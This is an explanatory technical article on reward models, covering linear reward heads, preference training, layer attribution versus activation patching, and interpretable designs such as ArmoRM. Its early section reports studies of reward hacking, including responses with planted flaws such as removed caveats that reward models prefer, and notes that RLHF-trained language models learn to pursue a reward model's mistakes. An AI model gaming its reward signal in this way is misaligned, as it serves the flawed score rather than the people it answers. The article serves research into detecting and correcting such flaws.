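# Reward-model features and the linear reward head: when are explanations of a reward score faithful?

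## How a reward model scores a text, and what a faithful attribution is

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward in older reinforcement learning came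 from a fixed environment, such as the points in a game, but in RLHF it comes from a learned network, so the language model also learns to pursue the reward model's mistakes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best of several responses when a language model is in use.

The mistakes can be large and specific to one kind of flaw. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) paired sound answers with "hacked" versions that keep the original's length and structure but contain one planted flaw. Eight open reward models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of the test pairs. But when the flaw was the removal of necessary caveats from a legal or policy answer, one of the eight scored the sound version higher only 21 per cent of the time, far below chance. The last step of the computation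 is simple enough to suggest that the reason for such a score is easy to find.

### From text to score

The standard design starts from a pretrained language model, which is a transformer: a stack of layers that keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and updates all of these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each token separately. Because these models read from left to right, only the vector at the last token can depend on the whole prompt and the whole response, and the scoring step reads the vector there. A final normalisation rescales it. The result is the feature vector φ(x, y), for prompt x and response y. One linear layer, the reward head, then replaces the layer that would have predicted the next word:

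r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of φ, and b is a constant. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) analyzes two open models. In one of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the transformer has 32 layers and φ has 4,096 entries, so the head holds about four thousand of the model's 7.5 billion parameters. Anything the model has learned about facts, tone or reasoning can affect the score only through φ.

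Some systems depart from this design. A "judge", a language model that writes out its verdict, has no reward head to analyse. ArmoRM, the other model that Nadaf studies, has 19 linear outputs for different qualities and a second network that mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt. Those proportions are the same for two responses to one prompt, so the difference between their scores is still linear in the difference between their features, but the direction that replaces w changes from prompt to prompt.

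### What preference training fixes, and what it leaves free

The usual training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It gives every contestant a positive strength and sets the chance of winning equal to that contestant's share of the two strengths combined. Write each strength as e raised to the score, and the chance that the preferred response beats the rejected one becomes

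P(preferred beats rejected | x) = σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Each preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Δr is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and σ(Δr) is the probability the model assigns to that preference. This probability is 50 per cent when Δr is 0, 73 per cent when Δr is 1 and 95 per cent when Δr is 3. Training adjusts the network to make −log σ(Δr) small on average over the pairs.

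With a linear head, Δr = w·Δφ, where Δφ is the feature vector of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and the constant b cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. If the transformer is frozen, this is exactly true, with the vectors Δφ as inputs, w as the coefficients, and no intercept. Each pair moves w along its Δφ by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(Δr), so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes w.

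Now add to every score an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone. The difference becomes

[r(x, preferred) + c(x)] − [r(x, rejected) + c(x)] = Δr,

and nothing in the loss has changed. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, spell out the consequences. The Bradley-Terry loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of responses within a prompt all stay exactly as they were, whatever c is. If a poem gets 7 and a piece of code gets 4, the loss gives no reason to think the poem better. Regression on numerical ratings behaves differently, since it penalises any shift away from the rated average of a prompt.

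The level of a score can be useful on some datasets, even if it looks like noise on others. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated that differences between prompts account for 34 to 64 per cent of the variance in the scores of six reward models, but almost none of the variance in the human ratings. On the older HelpSteer set, where the ratings do differ by prompt, they selected the top-scoring 30 per cent of all responses, pooled across prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score an estimate of its prompt's average. The subtraction lowered the rated helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was largest for a model trained on pairwise preferences, so a network can learn an informative level even when no term in its loss trains it to.

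An explanation of a single raw score partly describes something that preference training never determined. An explanation of Δr, the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, is more reliable because whatever the responses share cancels before attribution begins.

### Linear in the features, nonlinear in the rest

The score is exactly linear in φ. It is strongly nonlinear in the text, which passes through dozens of layers to produce φ, and just as nonlinear in the weights of those layers. Most of the difficulty with explaining reward scores comes from assuming that linearity in φ makes the score less nonlinear in the text or the weights.

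Suppose someone writes the feature vector as a sum of pieces, φ = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. The pieces might come from different layers, or from a dictionary of readable features. Then

w·φ = w·u₁ + w·u₂ + … + w·uₙ,

and each term looks like that piece's contribution to the score. The equation is true, but it is true of every way of cutting φ up. Take w = (2, −1) and φ = (3, 1), which gives a score of 5. Cut along the coordinates, the shares are 6 and −1. Cut φ instead into (100, 0) and (−97, 1), and the shares are 200 and −195. Both sets add up perfectly. They would also add up if w were random and the transformer had never seen a word of text. A share of w·φ is an accounting identity. A company can divide its profit over its departments to the last penny, and the division still does not settle what the profit would be if one department closed.

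A component's share of the score can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. In a toy network, the score is the sum of the outputs of two components, A and B. A outputs 5, and B takes A's output as input and adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 5, which is currently 0. Their shares are therefore 5 and 0. If A is removed, B outputs 5 instead and the score doesn't change, even though A's share was the whole score. Nadaf distinguishes a component's contribution from the effect of removing it, and offers this kind of compensation as the reason why a late layer may have a large share but little effect, while an early layer may have an unremarkable share even though everything after it depends on it. The final normalisation complicates removal further because it divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, so removing one layer's output also rescales the contributions of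 all the others.

### Three questions, and faithfulness to each

An attribution assigns shares of a score to layers, features, words or training examples. People may use one to see how the score for a given input adds up, to predict how the score would change if a word, feature or layer were different, or to estimate what the score would have been without some training example. The same attribution can work well for one of these purposes and not at all for another, so it makes little sense to call it faithful without saying to what.

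*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful attribution relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. For each intervention, one uses the attribution to predict the change in the output before running the altered model. The first condition, agreement, is that the predicted and observed changes differ by at most ξ. The second, validity, is that the interventions put the model into states that its training covered. The paper defines these conditions for a language model's output, but that output is also a product of a hidden vector and a list of weights, so the definition applies unchanged to r = w·φ + b.

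For the question of how a score adds up, an attribution is faithful if its shares sum to the score, or to Δr, and any remainder is reported. Such shares exactly predict the effect of one intervention, in which subtracting the piece uₖ from φ just before the head is applied lowers the score by w·uₖ. This follows from algebra alone and does not guarantee validity, because the vector φ − uₖ may be one that the transformer would never produce for any text. Nadaf's software checks that the shares plus the constant reproduce the model's score to floating-point precision, which is a good test of the code but cannot reveal a misleading explanation.

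The effect of changing part of the input or the model has to be measured, and here a faithful attribution predicts the change in score after everything downstream is recomputed. One can test a word by editing the response and scoring it again, or a layer by replacing its output with the output from a run on another response, which is called activation patching. In both cases the result depends on the replacement. Madsen and colleagues object to common replacements for a missing word, such as a vector of zeros or a random token, because a model that never saw them in training is extrapolating, and the measured effect may have little to do with the word. They instead train the model with masked tokens from the start, so that it learns to handle missing words. Ordinary reward models have no such baseline, so a word's effect on the score is defined only relative to a chosen replacement.

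A faithful attribution to a training example predicts how the score would change if the model were retrained without that example. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) discusses data attribution alongside attribution to input features and model components. It describes leave-one-out retraining as the most direct form of data attribution, in which one trains a model on the whole dataset, trains it again without one example, and compares the results. For a reward model, one also has to specify what is retrained. A head refit recomputes only w and keeps φ fixed, while full retraining also lets the features change. People usually mean full retraining when they ask what an example taught the model.

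Full retraining is also noisy. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeatedly trained reward models of 1.7 billion parameters with the same configuration, the resulting models ordered 15 to 19 per cent of the response pairs within a prompt differently. This variation can hide the effect of removing a single preference pair from several thousand, so comparing just two runs will rarely be enough to measure that effect.

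Shares can add up to the score without answering either of the other two questions, about removal and training data. In the network with components A and B, the shares add up exactly but are useless for predicting what removing a component would do. Shares also add up when the head has random weights, which no training example has shaped, so the sum alone can't show what any example did.

Knowing how an edit changes the score also doesn't tell us which training data produced that effect. A reward model may score confident phrasing higher because the underlying language model already separated confident from hesitant text before anyone collected preferences. Or a hundred preference pairs may each have trained the model to favor confident phrasing, so that leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, while leaving out all hundred changes a great deal. Zhang and colleagues list this failure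 to capture interactions among the known weaknesses of leave-one-out.

### Explaining by features and explaining by examples

An explanation of a reward score can be feature-based or example-based. A feature-based explanation attributes the score to properties of the response or parts of the model, such as the answer's length or an active direction in φ that tracks polite refusals. An example-based explanation attributes it to the response's resemblance to training data, such as preference pairs in which annotators chose the more detailed answer. Many people find examples easier to grasp and to argue with than a list of directions. But examples are also easier to misread, because "the model scored it this way because of these pairs" sounds like a claim about training even when the method has only measured distance between feature vectors. Madsen and colleagues, whose model retrieves the training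 data most similar to its output, explicitly decline to claim that the retrieved data influenced the output. Two texts can be close in a finished model's φ because of what the network learned from a third, so closeness alone doesn't show that one influenced the score of the other.

The distinction has practical weight because people act on these explanations. Liu and colleagues use one to edit the reward head. They collect pairs in which a model wrongly prefers the hacked response, average the feature differences (hacked minus sound) for each type of flaw, and treat the averages as directions of hacking. Let P be the projection onto the space that those directions span. The edited head is

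w_new = w − αPw,

where α sets the strength of the edit. The transformer stays as it was. On the types of flaw that they targeted, the share of pairs in which the sound answer wins rose by 21.1 percentage points on average over the eight models, and by 13.7 points over the better of two fine-tuning baselines.

The edit changes only the linear head, so it changes any score by exactly −α(Pw)·φ, which is known without running the transformer again. Linearity also explains why the strengths that Liu and colleagues selected on separate development data all lie above 1, between 1.10 and 2.50. At α = 1, the average margin on the misjudged pairs behind each direction is exactly zero, so some of them would still be misjudged. Above 1, the edited heads penalise the hacking directions instead of ignoring them. The algebra cannot guarantee that those directions represent only hacking. Liu and colleagues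 also tested the edited models on the hard subset of RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models. For one model, accuracy on the mathematics pairs fell from 36.2 to 28.9 per cent, even though its average over all the domains of that subset rose. Nadaf, who proposes edits of the same kind, leaves open whether their effects carry over to a language model trained against the edited score.

Repairing the data is a harder case. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving more weight to each pair in the Skywork preference dataset would change the reward model's loss on each part of RM-Bench. It then calculates the pair weights that should produce the desired change, and retrains the model with them. The surface cues it targets do predict the preferred response in this dataset, so a search for wrong labels could find none and leave the bias in place. Because retraining changes φ as well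 as w, how well the pair weights work depends on how accurately the method estimates the effects of retraining.

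## Attributing the score to layers, and checking by patching activations

A transformer builds its feature vector by adding up the outputs of its layers, so it is natural to divide a score among them. The software library reward-lens, which Nadaf presented in an April 2026 preprint, computes each layer's share for reward models with a linear head. It can also replace a layer's output and measure the change in the score. In the preprint's main experiment, the two methods ranked the layers very differently, and Nadaf concludes that linear attribution does not predict causal importance. That warning is probably right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because the two methods measure different quantities, which would disagree even without measurement error.

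### The score as a sum of layer outputs

At the last token, the computation starts from a vector e that represents the token itself. Each layer's attention part reads the current total and adds a vector to it, and the layer's MLP then does the same. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (Skywork for short) has 32 layers, numbered from 0, so the final total is

h = e + a₀ + m₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + a₃₁ + m₃₁,

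where a and m stand for the attention and MLP outputs. If the reward head read h directly, the score would be

r = w·e + (w·a₀ + w·m₀) + … + (w·a₃₁ + w·m₃₁) + b.

Each of the 64 components and the starting vector gets a share of the score. For a preference pair, the library computes the shares for both responses and subtracts one set from the other, which splits Δr into shares. The method adapts direct logit attribution, which splits a language model's logits, its scores for possible next words. A reward model has one list of weights instead of one for each word in the vocabulary, so there is only one set of shares.

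The library can also project the running total onto w after each layer to find the depth at which the gap between the two responses first reaches half its final value. On Skywork, this depth is about 90 per cent of the way through the network. It is earlier on ArmoRM, at 64 to 78 per cent on average, and varies much more from pair to pair.

Nadaf applied these methods to about 695 pairs per model from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, with 200 pairs each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and 95 for verbosity. In both models, MLP 31, the last component before the head, had one of the ten largest shares in at least 192 of the 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, correctness and safety. On Skywork, MLP 30 and MLP 29 were in the top ten nearly as often. The top-ten lists for different qualities were also similar on Skywork. For any two qualities, 82 to 100 per cent of the components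 on at least one list were on both. A list that hardly changes between a helpfulness pair and a safety pair does little to explain why a particular response lost.

### What the final normalisation does to the sum

The head reads φ, which is h after the final normalisation. In Llama models this step divides h by its root-mean-square size, s(h), and multiplies each entry by a fixed gain learned in training. The gain can be folded into the weights to give a new list w̃, and the score is then

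r = (w̃·e + w̃·a₀ + w̃·m₀ + … + w̃·m₃₁) / s(h) + b.

This sum is still exact if every share carries the factor 1/s(h). According to Nadaf's appendix on the model wrapper, however, the library treats the normalisation as absorbed into w and reports raw projections onto w, while the real score still passes through the normalisation. Nadaf calls this a small inconsistency and reports that it hardly affects the depths at which preferences form. But s(h) differs from text to text, so no fixed w can absorb it. Raw projections add up to w·h + b, which is generally not the score. The library tests whether the shares add up to the score, and this test can pass only if the code applies the normalisation in a step the appendix omits.

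Even correctly scaled shares need care when comparing two responses, because each response has its own s(h). Suppose a component adds the same vector u to both totals, with w̃·u = 5, and that s(h) is 10 for the preferred response and 12.5 for the rejected one. The component's shares are then 0.5 and 0.4, so it contributes 0.1 to Δr even though it added the same vector in both runs.

Normalisation makes a component's share of the score most misleading when the share is used to predict the effect of removing that component. As a simple example, suppose normalisation just divides by the vector's length, with h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0). The length is 5, so φ = (0.6, 0.8) and the score is 0.6. Component A supplied (3, 0) and component B supplied (0, 4), so A's share is 0.6 and B's is 0. Removing B leaves (3, 0), which has length 3, and the score rises to 1 because B was lowering it by making the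 vector longer.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). For every attention head, across 1,000 sequences, they computed the head's share of the correct word's logit with the scale frozen. They then subtracted the head's output just before the normalisation, recomputed the scale and recorded how much the logit changed. The average gap between the share and the recorded change was 49 per cent of the average size of the change. They also fine-tuned a version of the model in which the normalisation divides by a constant, and there the error was zero, as it must be when the scale is fixed. The source of the error is the same in Skywork, but the figure of 49 per cent may not carry over, because GPT-2's normalisation differs slightly from Llama's and Skywork is about sixty times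 larger than GPT-2 Small.

Exact layer shares can be computed without freezing the scale. *IG-Lens* (2026) integrates the gradient of a language model's output along the path from the running total before a layer to the total after it, with the normalisation inside the path. The integral of a gradient equals the difference between the values at the two ends, so the layer shares add up exactly to the overall change. With a single reward score, one could skip the integral and subtract the score read from the running total before the layer from the score read after it, applying the normalisation both times. These shares are also exact, but both methods only divide the overall change among the layers and don't show how the output would change if a layer's contribution were altered.

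### The patching experiment

Nadaf used activation patching to find out what the layers do. The library runs the model on the preferred response but replaces one component's output with the output that the same component produced on the rejected response. The library then recomputes everything later in the network, and the change in score is the component's patch effect. Patching all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair on one A100 graphics processor, so all 695 pairs would take about two weeks per model. Nadaf patched only the first pair listed for each of three qualities.

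For each of these pairs, the Spearman correlation measures how closely the ranking of the 64 components by the size of their shares matches their ranking by the size of their patch effects. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Pair | Skywork: correlation (p-value) | ArmoRM: correlation (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | −0.445 (0.0002) | −0.282 (0.024) |
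| correctness | −0.255 (0.042) | +0.125 (0.325) |
| safety | −0.067 (0.598) | +0.075 (0.556) |

The averages are −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, MLP 31, MLP 30 and MLP 29 have the largest shares, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. MLP 0, MLP 1 and attention 0 have the largest patch effects, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09 points, while patching the late MLPs has almost no effect. On the correctness pair, attention layers 11, 9 and 14 have the largest patch effects, between 13 and 16 points.

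On the library's web page, Nadaf summarises the correlations as "negative to zero, never positive", which is true of the two averages but not of the six pairs. The p-values are less informative than they look, because they treat the 64 components as independent observations when all 64 belong to one computation on one pair. A small p-value therefore doesn't indicate what another pair would show. The result also depends on the choice of statistic. On the ArmoRM correctness pair, the Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes themselves instead of the ranks, is +0.42 (p = 0.0005). For ArmoRM, the library also projects onto the plain average of the model's 19 output directions, so the shares describe a substitute for ArmoRM's actual score.

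### Direct and total effects

In the previous section's toy network, B made up the whole loss after A was removed. Compensation can also be partial. For example, component A might add 2 to the score, and a later component B might read A's output and subtract three quarters of it, or 1.5, leaving a score of 0.5. If A is removed, B has nothing to subtract, and the score falls to 0. A's share is 2, but removing it changes the score by only 0.5.

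*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes such cases with terms from the study of causation. A component's direct effect is the change in the final output when that component's output changes and all the others keep their original values. For A, this is 2. The total effect is the change when everything downstream recomputes, which for A is 0.5. The difference, −1.5, is A's indirect effect through B.

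A layer's share is its direct effect on the score, as long as the normalisation scale stays fixed. Activation patching measures the total effect, which is how much the score would change without the layer. Total effects cannot replace shares because they do not sum to the score. Removing A lowers the score by 0.5 and removing B alone raises it by 1.5, so the two contributions would sum to −1, but the network's score is 0.5.

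McGrath and colleagues measured both kinds of effect in a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,209 prompts about facts. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. When they replaced the output of a middle layer, later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Part of this compensation came from another attention layer that took over. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally reduce support for the leading answer, as B does, and reduced it less when there was less support to begin with. The very last layers had only direct effects, since almost nothing comes after them.

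These results make a negative correlation unsurprising. If direct effects tend to grow with depth and total effects tend to shrink, then ranking all 64 components together will produce a negative correlation, even if the two measures agree perfectly among layers of similar depth. Nadaf suggests that the disagreement is stronger in reward models than in language models because a single output leaves more room for redundant paths to compensate. However, McGrath and colleagues also found little correlation between the two measures outside the late layers of a language model, which scores a whole vocabulary.

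### What the patches replaced

The results for the late layers are the most puzzling, because direct and total effects should agree there. Nadaf attributes the tiny patch effects of the late MLPs to redundancy, meaning that parallel paths compensate when a late MLP is removed. That cannot explain the result for MLP 31, because every other component has produced its output by the time MLP 31 runs, and only the normalisation and the head remain. If MLP 31's share of Δr is really 5.60 points, swapping its output at the last token should change the score by roughly that much.

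A likelier cause is the way the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position, from the start of the sequence to the end of the shorter one. If the rejected response is shorter, the copying stops before the last token of the preferred response. MLP 31's output at earlier tokens cannot affect the score, because no later layer moves information between tokens, so its patch effect would be exactly zero however much it contributes to the score. If the rejected response is longer, the last token of the preferred response receives an output from the middle of the rejected one. The missing normalisation may also contribute, since dividing a raw projection of 5.60 by a large s(h) gives fewer points.

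Early patches have the opposite problem of changing too much. The prompt is the same in both runs and the model reads from left to right, so a patch has no effect at the prompt's tokens, but it alters the response at every position it covers. Patching the output of MLP 0 therefore nearly swaps the text, except that the starting vector e still represents the original word while the MLP output belongs to the word at the same position in the other response. Over the 200 helpfulness pairs, the scores of the two responses differ by 6.4 points on average. A patch that only made the preferred response look like the rejected one should have an effect of about that size, but patching MLP 0 had an effect of 30.31. The patched network was probably in a state that no text would produce, which fails the validity condition that Madsen and colleagues set for faithfulness tests. The library includes a module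 that flags patched activations far from those of normal runs, but the correlations come from the plain patcher.

Researchers who patch language models usually avoid this problem with matched prompts. Baroni and colleagues, for example, used prompts of equal length in which only names, places and objects changed, always at the same positions. Ordinary preference pairs don't line up this way, so they are less useful for patching than they seem.

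### A fairer comparison

The closest check on the shares would compare direct effects with direct effects. Take the total h for the preferred response, replace one component's last-token output u by its output u′ on the rejected response, leave every other component's output alone, and apply the normalisation N and the head:

direct effect = w·N(h) − w·N(h − u + u′).

Two ordinary runs of the model provide all the vectors in this formula, so the check could cover all 695 pairs with little extra compute. Apart from the normalisation, the answer follows from algebra, so the comparison would measure how large an error the frozen scale causes in a reward model. For the heads of GPT-2 Small, that error was 49 per cent.

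Anyone who plans to edit or remove a layer also needs to know whether a layer's share of the score predicts its total effect. This could be tested by patching only the last token, or by using pairs of the same length that differ by a small edit. Thirty pairs would take about 15 hours per model at the speed Nadaf reports, and would show how much the correlation varies. Computing the correlation separately for early, middle and late layers would keep depth from producing it. The preprint advises using attribution to explore, and patching before claiming that a layer is a cause. This advice is sound regardless of the six correlations, because it follows from the difference between direct and total effects.

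### Concept directions added next to the head

Nadaf reports another causal experiment, with much cleaner results. For each of six concepts, the library takes pairs of texts in which one shows more of the concept than the other, averages the differences between their hidden vectors, and scales the average to length 1 to get a direction v. It measures the cosine between v and w, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It then adds αv to the hidden vector at the last token, for six values of α from −2 to 2, and fits a straight line to the changes in score. The last column below is the slope divided by the cosine, calculated here from the values reported for Skywork.

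| Concept | Cosine with w | Slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 2.95 |
| verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | 2.82 |
| helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 2.92 |
| formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 2.87 |
| confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 2.93 |
| hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 2.90 |

Nadaf takes the straight line for agreement as a strong sign that the model represents the concept as a linear direction. But the library adds the vector at the final layer unless the user chooses another, and nothing then stands between the addition and the score except the normalisation and the head. Without the normalisation, the change in score would be

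w·(αv) = α × (length of w) × (cosine between v and w).

This is a straight line for every direction, including a random one, and its slope divided by the cosine always equals the length of w. The normalisation rescales the line and bends it only slightly while αv is small compared with h. If Nadaf used the default layer, we would expect the nearly constant ratio in the table. In that case the slopes just measure the cosines again and add no evidence about how the model computes its scores.

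On ArmoRM the same ratio varies from about 0.05 to 0.10. This is also consistent with the algebra, because the library takes the cosine with the average of the 19 output directions, while the real score uses a different mixture.

Cosines near 0.3 are far from chance, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.016. But the directions for confidence and hedging, which are nearly opposite concepts, both point towards higher reward by almost the same amount. The six directions may share a component unrelated to their names, such as a general difference in quality between the two sets of example texts.

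Editing the text can also move the score in the opposite direction to the slope. The directions for confidence and verbosity both have positive slopes, but in a small set of probes Skywork scored authoritative phrasing lower than hedged phrasing (a Cohen's d, the mean change divided by its standard deviation, of −2.08) and longer versions lower than shorter ones (−1.13). Flattering agreement with a false claim also lowered the score (−5.82). To reconcile this with the agreement direction, Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. The probes used only two or three pairs each, which Nadaf acknowledges is too few for reliable effect sizes, so they cannot settle which interpretation is right. Adding v at a middle layer would be a better test, because later layers could then respond to it. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much of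 the response is specific to the concept.

### Estimating patch effects from gradients

The cost of exact patching is the reason why Nadaf has one pair per quality, and a common way around it is attribution patching. It estimates the total effect of replacing an activation a by a′ from the gradient of the score at a:

estimated change = ∇r·δ, with δ = a′ − a.

One backward pass gives the gradients for all components at once. If we ignore the normalisation, the gradient with respect to the last MLP's output is w, so the estimate for that component equals the difference in shares. For earlier components, the gradient also includes the output's effect through later layers. In the network where B subtracts three quarters of A's output, the gradient with respect to A is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Removing A means δ = −2, so the estimate is −0.5, which is the correct total effect.

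The estimate is exact there because B responds linearly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse what happens when the response is curved. They write the error as

true change − estimated change = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the patched activation. If the output were a² and a patch moved a from 1 to 3, the true change would be 8, the gradient estimate would be 4 and the curvature term would supply the missing 4. In a large network H is far too big to write out, but one extra backward pass gives the product Hδ, which is all that the correction needs.

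Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than from the patched component itself. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The final normalisation is not the main source either. Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation layers from GPT-2 Small and found that attribution patching was no more accurate, although the removal eliminated all the error from direct effects.

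The correction helps much more on some tasks than on others. Zhang and Wang tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model of the same family and size as Skywork, with sentences in which the model has to work out who receives something. They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Attribution patching had an error of 19.8 per cent. The second-order correction reduced it to 8.4 per cent, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps with a correction at each reduced it to 3.5 per cent. On factual recall, the five-step version reduced the same model's error only from 53.2 to 48.7 per cent. On Pythia-410M, a smaller model, a single correction raised the error from 22.3 to 47.5 per cent, because the patch moved the activation too far for a second-order formula to be accurate. Using five steps reduced the error to 18.0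 per cent.

The failure on Pythia matters most for reward models. The remainder grows with the cube of δ's length, and Zhang and Wang's patches came from changing one token or swapping a name. Two responses in a preference pair can differ at almost every token, so δ will usually be much larger. Gradient estimates for whole preference pairs therefore need to be checked against exact patches, at least on a sample.

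Patching a sample of components exactly can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for many components on one prompt share a sign. They shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, a language model, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates exactly. A component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so corrections learned from earlier factual prompts cut the error in a component's average effect by 75 to 79 per cent, with no exact patches on the new prompts.

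A reward model with 64 components can be patched exactly on a few dozen pairs. Corrections of this kind would be more useful for single attention heads or neurons, where exact patching on every pair is impractical. They would have to be learned on pairs of the same kind as those under study, since the errors recur within a task. They also apply only to components patched one at a time, and accurate single effects do not determine what happens when several components change together.

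## Reward models built on named or sparse features

Transformer layers aren't designed to be interpretable, which limits how much MLP 31's share of a reward score can explain. Some researchers therefore build reward models whose last step is a weighted sum of named quantities. ArmoRM sums ratings such as honesty and verbosity, and a newer design, SARM, sums the features of a sparse autoencoder. Because these quantities affect the score only through the weighted sum, the direct effect of changing one equals its total effect, and shares no longer disagree with patch effects.

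People who call a reward model built on named or sparse features interpretable may mean that its terms add up exactly to the score, that each term measures what its name suggests, or that editing a text to have more of some quality will change the score as that quality's weight implies. The architecture guarantees the exact sum, but the other two claims need evidence. Much of the evidence offered for the claim about edits is actually about whether the terms measure what their names suggest.

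### ArmoRM: nineteen ratings and a gate

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, started from an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters. They froze its transformer, saved the feature vectors of responses from eight datasets, and fitted a linear regression from φ to 19 kinds of rating. The predicted rating for objective i is

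rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ·φ(x, y).

They use ratings because preference pairs discard information. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

A second network, the gate, then sets how much each rating counts. It has three hidden layers and takes as input the transformer's vector at the last token of the prompt. Its outputs gᵢ(x) are never negative and add up to 1. Safety should count for a lot when the prompt invites a dangerous answer, but it hardly matters for a maths problem.

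One more step deals with length. Most of the predicted ratings rise with predicted verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple λᵢ of the verbosity rating from each. They choose λᵢ so that the adjusted rating has no rank correlation with verbosity on a dataset called UltraFeedback. The score is

R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) (rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity) = Σᵢ cᵢ(x) rᵢ.

The coefficient cᵢ equals gᵢ for every objective except verbosity, whose coefficient is g_verbosity − Σᵢ gᵢλᵢ and can be negative. Substituting the formula for rᵢ gives R = w(x)·φ(x, y), with w(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ(x)wᵢ. For a fixed prompt, the score is linear in both the ratings and φ, and Δr is exactly the sum of the shares cᵢ(x)Δrᵢ.

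The division fails when the prompt changes. Suppose the only objectives are helpfulness and safety, and ignore the verbosity adjustment. One prompt has gate weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and its response is rated 0.6 and 0.5, for a score of 0.58. Another prompt has weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and its response is rated 0.7 and 0.1, for a score of 0.28. The change in ratings accounts for none of the 0.30 drop if we use the first prompt's weights, but 0.25 of it if we use the second's, and both calculations are correct. Explaining why ArmoRM scores one conversation below another therefore requires a convention for dividing the change between gate weights and ratings. A separate problem is that preference training never fixed the level of each prompt's scores.

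Wang and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets and kept everything else frozen. The loss multiplies the score difference by a learned factor that starts at 100, so even the small average differences Nadaf measured on ArmoRM (0.02 to 0.10) can express clear preferences. On RewardBench the finished model scored 89.0, compared with 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters and 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its transformer. Its largest gains over that reward model were on difficult chat pairs (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), and it scored slightly lower on ordinary chat. These figures don't separate the effect of the gate from that of the additional ratings.

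### Do ArmoRM's names fit?

The feature names come from the datasets. The documentation that Wang and colleagues published with the model's weights lists five ratings from HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback, five for code, one safety label and three general scores. Helpfulness appears twice because two datasets rated it. If "overall quality" accounts for a large share of the reward score, that shows only that the response was good.

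The documentation also has a worked example, in which a user asks for synonyms of "beautiful". Its code confirms that the weighted ratings add up exactly to the score, but the largest coefficient, 0.199, belongs to code complexity, which has nothing to do with the question. The next largest in magnitude are −0.109 for HelpSteer verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback instruction-following. The model produces a code-complexity rating for any text, but there is no reason to think that the rating still measures code complexity when the text is a list of synonyms. The gate is trained only to rank responses correctly, so if the code-complexity direction happens to help with vocabulary questions, training will tend to increase its weight on them.

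Despite the negative coefficient for verbosity, a longer list of synonyms could score higher or lower, because lengthening the response would also change the other ratings, most of which rise with verbosity. The adjustment sets a correlation to zero on UltraFeedback, which doesn't show what the correlation would be on another dataset or how editing a particular response would change its score.

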